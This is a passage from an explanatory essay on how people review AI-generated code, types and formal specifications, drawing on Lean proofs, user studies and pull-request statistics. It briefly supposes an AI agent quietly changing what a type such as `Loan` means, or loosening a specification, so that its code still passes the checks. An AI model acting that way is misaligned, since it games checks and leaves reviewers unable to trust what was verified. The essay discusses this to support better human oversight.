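A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the release had contained `z.re < 0` instead of `z.re < 1`, no number could have met both conditions. The statement would have been trivially true, and every proof checker would have accepted a short proof of it. Comparator would have accepted it too, because the challenge file used the release's own wording for these theorems.

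Somebody therefore had to read the three statements after the release. This was a small job, since the statements take up about ten lines and the definitions behind them were already in Mathlib. The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, but Rubinstein published an explanation of why the other statements express the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions.

### What carries over to ordinary software

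The same arrangement can work for programs, and Djinnlang's checking tool already does much of this for Dafny. The Lean tools add two useful checks. Comparator also compares the definitions that a statement uses. In the library program, an agent could leave the signature of `fine_in_cents` alone but change what `Loan` means, and a tool that compared only signatures would miss the change. `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. An equivalent report for Python would list every `Any` and suppressed error that a function relies on, including those in the functions it calls.

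The statement is harder to reproduce for ordinary software. Mathematicians had agreed on the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis for over a century, and experts had examined the Lean version before the proof existed. Nobody has done that work for a request such as "remove duplicates". The 17-million-line proof also establishes the theorem as well as the short one does, whereas users of software care about speed, security and other things that a specification may leave out.

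Even in mathematics, few statements are as easy to check as that of the Riemann hypothesis. The Xena post describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is reasonable evidence that the list doesn't leave out a group, because the theorem would then be false, but it would be weaker evidence that the list doesn't include too much.

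In other cases, the Lean code proves less than the accompanying paper. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume so.

A written proof and its Lean version can also differ. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. When the two differ, a valid Lean proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. Alpöge avoided this problem by not releasing a written proof.

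Tools for ordinary software may let the AI write the statement as well as the proof. Formal, which uses Lean to check code, is designed for an agent to write both the properties and the proofs. In one of its examples, a function called `wrap` takes an index and a size, and the property requires the result to be at least 0 and less than the size whenever the size is positive. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy this property, and Lean would accept the proof.

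## What people have to review, and how well they do it

Lean can't report that a property like the one for `wrap` is too loose, so a person has to notice. That is only one of the tasks that generated code leaves to people. The library program has an example of each:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Write a type | Declare that a loan may have no due date, before any code exists |
| Approve a generated type | Decide whether `due: date` is right |
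| Judge a specification | Decide whether a postcondition for fines allows a negative fine |
| Answer a question about an example | State the fine for a book returned three days early |
| Approve a later change | Decide whether an agent may turn `due: date \| None` into `due: date` |

These tasks require different knowledge. A librarian who has never programmed can state the fine for an early return. To judge a postcondition, the librarian would have to read it correctly and think about every loan it covers, including kinds of loan that it doesn't mention.

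### Choosing and approving types

Ore, Elbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden*, measured how well people choose types for existing code. They showed 71 programmers snippets from open-source robotics projects and asked for the physical unit of one variable in each. There were 21 options, such as meters, meters per second and "no units". In a line like this one, the name of `r` gives little away, but its unit must be meters per second, because multiplying it by a time gives a distance:

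```cpp
dist_meters = r * time_seconds;
```

The programmers chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. They took an average of 136 seconds to reach a correct answer. *An Empirical Study on Type Annotations*, a larger study of the same task with 97 developers, also found an accuracy of 51% and a time of about two minutes.

The participants had a much harder task than a librarian who declares the types of library records. Units are harder to choose than types such as `str`, and the participants were working on strangers' code. Ore and colleagues recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and three quarters had less than a year of experience with robots or similar systems.

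Most participants cited variable names to explain their choices. That could be a problem with generated code, because the names can reflect the generator's misreading. The generator that mistook dollars for Ether might well have called a variable `rent_in_ether`, and a reviewer who relied on that name would approve the wrong currency.

Ore and colleagues also tested suggestions. For some questions, the programmers saw a suggested unit with a warning that it might not be correct. Accuracy rose to 73% when the suggestion was right and fell to 28% when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are right, the expected accuracy is

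$$0.73p + 0.28(1 - p),$$

which is above 51% when *p* is above about 0.51. So suggestions help on average if slightly more than half of them are right, and current generators do far better than that on ordinary types.

The wrong suggestions in this experiment were random, so some must have been easy to dismiss. A generator's mistakes are usually more plausible. But participants who often saw bad suggestions may have become too suspicious of the good ones, which could explain why they rejected so many of them.

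Showing several options may help. In the larger study, three suggestions had the benefit of a single suggestion without the harm, and suggestions did not slow people down. In the library program, a tool could ask the librarian to choose between `date` and `date | None`, which would draw attention to missing due dates in a way that approving `due: date` alone does not.

### What a partial review adds

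In the invented example with *e* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.8, the checker caught 6 of 100 wrong programs. Suppose a reviewer now spots and corrects half of the wrong types. Then *s* falls to 0.4, and the checker catches

$$100 \times 0.3 \times (1 - 0.4) = 18.$$

If there are also 100 correct programs, then with the review, a program that passes has a 55% chance of being correct, up from 52% without it.

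The rates that Ore and colleagues measured give a less encouraging result. Of the 30 programs that a correct type would exclude, 24 have a wrong declared type. Reviewers who see a wrong suggestion end up with the right type 28% of the time, which corrects about 7 of the 24. The other 6 have the right type, but reviewers keep it only 73% of the time, which leaves about 4. The checker then catches about 11 of the 30 programs.

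| Who decides the types | *s* | Wrong programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| The generator alone | 0.8 | 6 |
| Reviewers with the accuracy measured for suggestions | 0.63 | 11 |
| People with the accuracy measured without suggestions | 0.49 | 15 |
| A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong types and keeps every right one | 0.4 | 18 |
| Somebody who is always right | 0 | 30 |

These figures are only illustrative. They combine invented values with results from a different task, and are calculated as if a wrong type never catches a wrong program.

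Suggestions from the generator can raise the accuracy of types overall and still reduce the number of bugs caught, because the generator's type is also likely to be wrong when its code is wrong, which is when the checker is most useful. A reviewer might therefore do better to write a few important types before seeing the generator's version, and use suggestions for the rest.

### Reading a formal specification

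*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can judge specifications in signal temporal logic, which describes how values may change over time. For example, a formula can require a robot's height to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. The 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win.

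Each participant judged 30 specifications and earned money for correct answers. They could answer that a specification was valid, invalid because no plan could meet it, or invalid because it allowed a plan that lost.

The average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the experiment were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

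Participants were biased towards approval. They were usually right about valid specifications, but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan. Suppose a specification requires a blue player to fetch the flag and return home, but doesn't require the player to avoid the red team. A reader can easily imagine a winning plan, but the specification also allows the player to run straight into an opponent. It has the same kind of error as the postcondition that let `Largest` return a number that wasn't in the array.

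Experience with formal methods helped only a little. The 13 participants who were familiar with them tended to score higher, but their scores varied a lot. They were also very confident, about equally when they were right and when they were wrong, so their confidence gave little indication of whether an approval was correct.

Replacing the symbols with English did not help either. Siu and colleagues showed participants each specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. The English version followed the formula's structure closely, so a freer summary, like those that claimcheck produces, might work better. Even if a specification language is easy to read, people may still have the harder job of thinking about everything the specification allows.

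Siu and colleagues also searched for research papers that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable or transparent. They found 25 that made this claim about human readers, but none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

### Writing a formal specification

Reading a specification is at least easier than writing one. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) studied linear temporal logic, which is a simpler relative of signal temporal logic and has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The project began after a speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic in a research talk and nobody noticed, including audience members who knew the logic.

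Over two years, one study tested students in three runs of a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. Many questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and decided whether a sequence of lights satisfied a formula. They made errors in all three tasks, most often when writing formulas from English. The researchers made errors similar to the students'.

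Some participants left out "always" or "eventually", or added one of them by accident. Suppose the requirement is that whenever the red light is on, the green light is on in the next state:

```text
always (Red implies after Green)
Red implies after Green
```

The top formula is correct. The bottom one applies only to the first state, so it allows the red light to come on later without the green light following. A correct program satisfies both formulas, so a successful check would not reveal the missing word.

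One round had 19 questions and took the students a median of 93 minutes, or about five minutes per question, including any time they left the survey open while doing something else. The formulas were short, and the students had recently had four lectures on the subject.

As with the Lean statements, the most dangerous errors are those that weaken the specification, such as the missing "always", because they don't cause a failure that somebody would investigate.

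Full specifications for real programs take much longer. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *SpecSyn* that manually verifying a parser for security certificates took five months. Their tool generates specifications for C programs, and they asked 17 students trained in the specification language to rate them.

The students rated how well each specification captured what the program was meant to do, from 1 to 5. They did not know where the specifications came from. The average rating was 4.07 for *SpecSyn*, 3.92 for an older tool called SpecGen, and 3.95 for the hand-written specifications, and the differences were not significant. But in a separate test on 50 programs, the best version of *SpecSyn* recovered only about 76% of the hand-written specifications, and SpecGen about 60%. The students gave low ratings to tools that recovered less than a third. This suggests readers notice when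 a specification covers very little, but may not notice when it leaves out a quarter of what it should contain. The evidence is indirect, because the students rated only one function from each of 14 projects, and the tools may have done better on those functions.

### A careful review of 300 problems

Reviewers can find errors in specifications when they have time, expertise and a clear method. For the AuxSpec benchmark, one of the researchers reviewed 300 programming problems, each with a precondition, two versions of the postcondition and a program in Lean. All 300 had already passed tests and checks by AI judges.

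The reviewer compared each part with the problem's description without consulting an AI model. A finding counted as an error only if it came with a test case that exposed it, a written explanation and a corrected file that compiled. This requirement prevents vague objections and makes the reviewer think about particular inputs, which the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did not have to do.

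The review found errors in 21 problems, and an attempt to prove the programs correct exposed one more, bringing the total to 22, or 7.3% of the problems. Ten postconditions, ten programs and three preconditions contained errors, with one problem counted twice. Easy problems had the highest error rate, 9.7%, compared with 5.5% for hard ones. A reviewer who skipped the easy problems would have missed a third of the faulty ones.

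Wang and colleagues also compared the review with attempts to prove that the two versions of each postcondition were equivalent. Between them, the two methods found 14 errors in the specifications, including the nine shared misunderstandings mentioned earlier:

| Found by | Errors |
|---|---|
| Review only | 9 |
| Both methods | 3 |
| Proof attempts only | 2 |

The reviewer had passed the last two. One contained a formula of this form:

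```lean
∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B
```

The formula `∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B` in the postcondition seems to require A and B to agree for every `i` below `n`. But Lean groups `i < n → A` together, so the formula also requires B to hold for every `i` from `n` upwards. No output could satisfy the postcondition, but it looked right to a person with experience in Lean.

The review found 12 of the 14 known errors. Its real success rate could be lower, because nobody knows how many errors both methods missed. Wang and colleagues don't report how long the review took.

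In a second review, two people checked 100 specifications that the trained models had written and the automatic tests had accepted. They found 90 correct. The other 10 were missing a limit on the inputs, such as a guarantee that the answer would fit in 32 bits. The postconditions were all correct. Twenty specifications went to both reviewers, who agreed on all of them, including two with errors.

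### Answering questions about examples

In TiCoder, described in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), users review proposed tests rather than formulas. They can accept a test, reject it or answer that the function shouldn't have to handle that input. In one version, a user who rejects a result can also supply the correct one.

TiCoder runs every test on every candidate program and chooses the test that divides the candidates most evenly. If a test passes on *a* candidates and fails on *b*, its score is

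$$\frac{\min(a, b)}{\max(a, b)}.$$

Suppose seven of ten candidates for `remove_duplicates` keep one copy of each number and three drop every repeated number. Seven candidates pass a test requiring [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] to yield [1, 2, 3, 4] and three fail it, so the test scores 3/7, or 0.43. All ten pass a test with no repeated numbers, so that test scores 0. TiCoder shows the user the test with the repeated 2 first, and the user's answer eliminates every candidate that follows the interpretation the user didn't intend.

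If all ten candidates keep one copy of a repeated number, every test that distinguishes only between the two readings scores 0, so TiCoder's scoring does not favor it. TiCoder may still show a test with a repeated number, and the user can reject the result. That would leave no suitable candidate, but it would reveal the misreading that all ten share.

Fakhoury and colleagues studied 15 programmers working with and without TiCoder. According to Lahiri, who worked on TiCoder, participants correctly judged 40% of the AI-generated code without it and 84% with it. Participants also reported less mental effort when using TiCoder, and most preferred working with it.

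This improvement is large, but the study was small and used short benchmark tasks. A larger simulation with four AI models took the answers to the questions from each task's reference solution instead of from a user. Within five questions, the share of tasks for which the model's first choice of program was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points. Real users would probably gain less, because they can misunderstand questions or get tired.

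Questions about examples suit people because they don't require the user to consider every possible input, but they cover only the inputs that come up. The librarian would immediately reject a fine of −60 cents for an early return, but might never be asked about a staff loan if no test includes one. Fakhoury and colleagues also expect difficulty with complicated tests, because users may not be able to tell whether they are right.

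### Comparing the results

These studies differ too much for their percentages to show which task people do best. In the unit study, participants could be wrong in twenty ways, but they had to consider only one variable to choose a unit. In capture the flag, participants had only three answers to choose from, but they had to consider every plan to answer correctly.

| Study | Task | Correct | Comparison |
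|---|---|---|---|
| Ore and colleagues | Choose one of 21 units | 51% | 5% by guessing |
| Siu and colleagues | Decide whether a specification guarantees a win | 45% | 50% by always approving |
| Fakhoury and colleagues | Judge AI-generated code with TiCoder | 84% | 40% without TiCoder |

The 7.3% from the AuxSpec review doesn't belong in this table because it is the share of problems with errors, not the share of judgements that were wrong. A reviewer who approved all 300 problems without reading them would have been right about 278, or 93%, so that overall accuracy can mean that a reviewer found no errors. The useful figure for the formula *e* × (1 − *s*) is the share of wrong types or specifications that the reviewer corrects.

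The comparisons within each study are more informative. People did worse when they saw a wrong suggestion, and they tended to approve specifications that allowed failure. They did better when they could judge specific examples. These results favor asking people for information the generator doesn't have over asking them to approve something it has already written.

### How people review agents' changes

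The participants in these experiments at least looked at what they had to judge, whereas in practice a change may reach a project without any visible human review.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. To compare agents with people, they then looked at projects that had pull requests from both:

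| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| With a recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI tools, as a share of those reviewed | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Reviewed only by people, as a share of those reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| With a person taking part in the review, as a share of all | 30.1% | 30.8% |

AI tools were the only reviewers for most of the reviewed pull requests, whether an agent or a person had written them. People took part about equally often in both groups, but about 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests gave instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

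The count of human reviews by Duma and colleagues doesn't show how careful those reviews were. The researchers included short remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") because they could not reliably separate them from detailed criticism. The count also leaves out any maintainer who read a change thoroughly and approved it without commenting. The figures cover every kind of change, so they don't show how often people looked at edits to types. In the study by Lee and colleagues, maintainers accepted nearly half of the agents' type-related pull requests, but that doesn't show how closely they read them.

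An AI reviewer can catch slips and may notice a misreading if it sees the original request. But like any second model used to check types, it may share the generator's errors. A team that requires approval for changes to a type skeleton should therefore specify that a person must give it.

People spend longer looking at code when they believe an AI wrote it, but they don't necessarily review it more thoroughly. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some parts as AI-generated and added a made-up prompt. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at labeled code, with the largest increases for complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which indicates how closely somebody is reading,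 did not change.

The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. The interviews are more relevant to independent checking. Seven of the 32 participants said they treated the prompt as a requirement and checked the code against it. Another seven used it only as documentation for understanding the code. The others did not report using it, although it was the only evidence on the screen of what the supposed user wanted.

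One of the files converted temperatures between Celsius, Fahrenheit and Kelvin, and its signatures typed all three as `float`. A reviewer who read only the signatures could not have found a wrong formula, and mypy would have accepted a Celsius value where a function needed Kelvin.

Developers regard trust as the main difficulty. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues held workshops with practitioners who had reviewed AI-generated changes spanning several files. Seventeen of them listed 64 problems, and those involving trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". One complaint was that AI tools present risky and routine code with the same confidence, so reviewers can't tell where to look.

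Together they designed a review tool that starts with an overview, then shows risk ratings for files and individual lines. They surveyed practitioners about it and received 97 responses, but discarded 54 as AI-generated. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 63% expected the tool to reduce their effort. They had only seen an animation of a prototype, so the survey measured interest rather than time saved. The risk ratings could mislead reviewers if the code generator supplies them, because a generator that has misread a request may not mark the resulting code as risky.

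### A rough estimate of the workload

Suppose an agent writes 50 functions in a day. Each is 18 lines long, the average length of the robotics snippets, and has three types, two for its parameters and one for its result. That makes 900 lines and 150 types. The studies give some idea of how long a person might need to review them:

| Task | Assumed speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read all the code | 77 lines in 10 minutes | About 2 hours |
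| Work out all 150 types | 136 seconds each | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| Work out only the 10 hardest types | 136 seconds each | 23 minutes |
| Read or write one short formula per function | 5 minutes each | About 4 hours |
| Answer five questions per function about examples | 20 seconds each | 1 hour 23 minutes |

The reading speed comes from the eye-tracking study, where files averaged 77 lines and participants had up to ten minutes for each. The times for types and formulas come from the unit study and the logic course. The 20 seconds per example is a guess. An experienced developer on a familiar project could be much faster, because the studies used unfamiliar code and the participants in the logic course were students.

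Even so, the estimate shows that reviewing types can take longer than reading code if the reviewer has to read the surrounding code to work out each type, as in the unit study. It becomes much quicker if the reviewer can approve most types at a glance and concentrate on the few difficult ones. The risk is that the reviewer will approve a difficult type because it looks easy, as `due: date` does.

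### When reading the interface saves work

A general comparison needs three quantities. Let *r* be the length of the interface or specification divided by the length of the code, and *k* the time it takes to review a line of it, compared with a line of code. Let *o* be the share of the code that the reviewer ends up reading anyway. Then

$$\frac{\text{time to review the interface}}{\text{time to read all the code}} = rk + o.$$

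Reviewing the interface saves time if this is less than 1.

| What people review | Length | Length of the code | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signature per function, in functions of 18 lines | 1 line | 17 lines | 0.06 |
| Specifications of Djinnlang's three test programs | 317 lines | 335 lines | 0.95 |
| Specification of Djinnlang's translator | 4,088 lines | 4,715 lines | 0.87 |

The figure for signatures is a rough calculation, and the Djinnlang figures come from line counts that Henniger and colleagues published. Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from November 2026, is at the far end of the scale, with 17 million lines for a statement only a few lines long.

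Suppose there are 6 lines of signature for every 100 lines of code, a line of signature takes five times as long to review as a line of code, and the reviewer reads 20% of the function bodies. Reviewing the signatures then takes 30% as long as reading all the code, and reading the bodies takes another 20%, so the review takes half as long as reading everything. If the reviewer has to open 80% of the functions to decide whether their types are right, the review takes 10% longer than reading everything.

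A review can also be short because it checks very little. Signatures are quick to read, but they allow both versions of `remove_duplicates` and a fine of 25 cents instead of 20. A reviewer who skips the function bodies saves time but misses such errors, and the library's customers may be the ones who find them. Full specifications can rule out these errors, but at Djinnlang's ratios the reviewer reads nearly as many lines of specification as they would have read of code. That may still be worthwhile, because a proof covers every input and a person reading code can easily miss a case.

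Lahiri points out that a single well-chosen class invariant, a condition that must always hold for a kind of object, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. In the library program, one invariant could require that a loan's due date, if it has one, is never before the borrowing date. A person would approve this invariant once, and the checker would apply it to every function that creates or changes a loan.

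The largest savings come when the code changes more often than the interface. If an agent rewrites the code *n* times under the same specification, the person reads the specification once instead of reading *n* versions of the code, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{rk}{n} + o.$$

With *r* = 0.95, *k* = 1 and *o* = 0, reviewing the specification takes 95% as long as reviewing one version of the code, and 9.5% as long as reviewing ten. Claude and GPT both wrote programs for the same Djinnlang specifications, so a reviewer could have read the specifications once for both sets of programs.

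This works only if the specification stays the same and a tool enforces it. If an agent proposes changing the skeleton in every pull request, the reviewer has to reread the skeleton each time, and enough of the code or the request to judge whether the change is needed.
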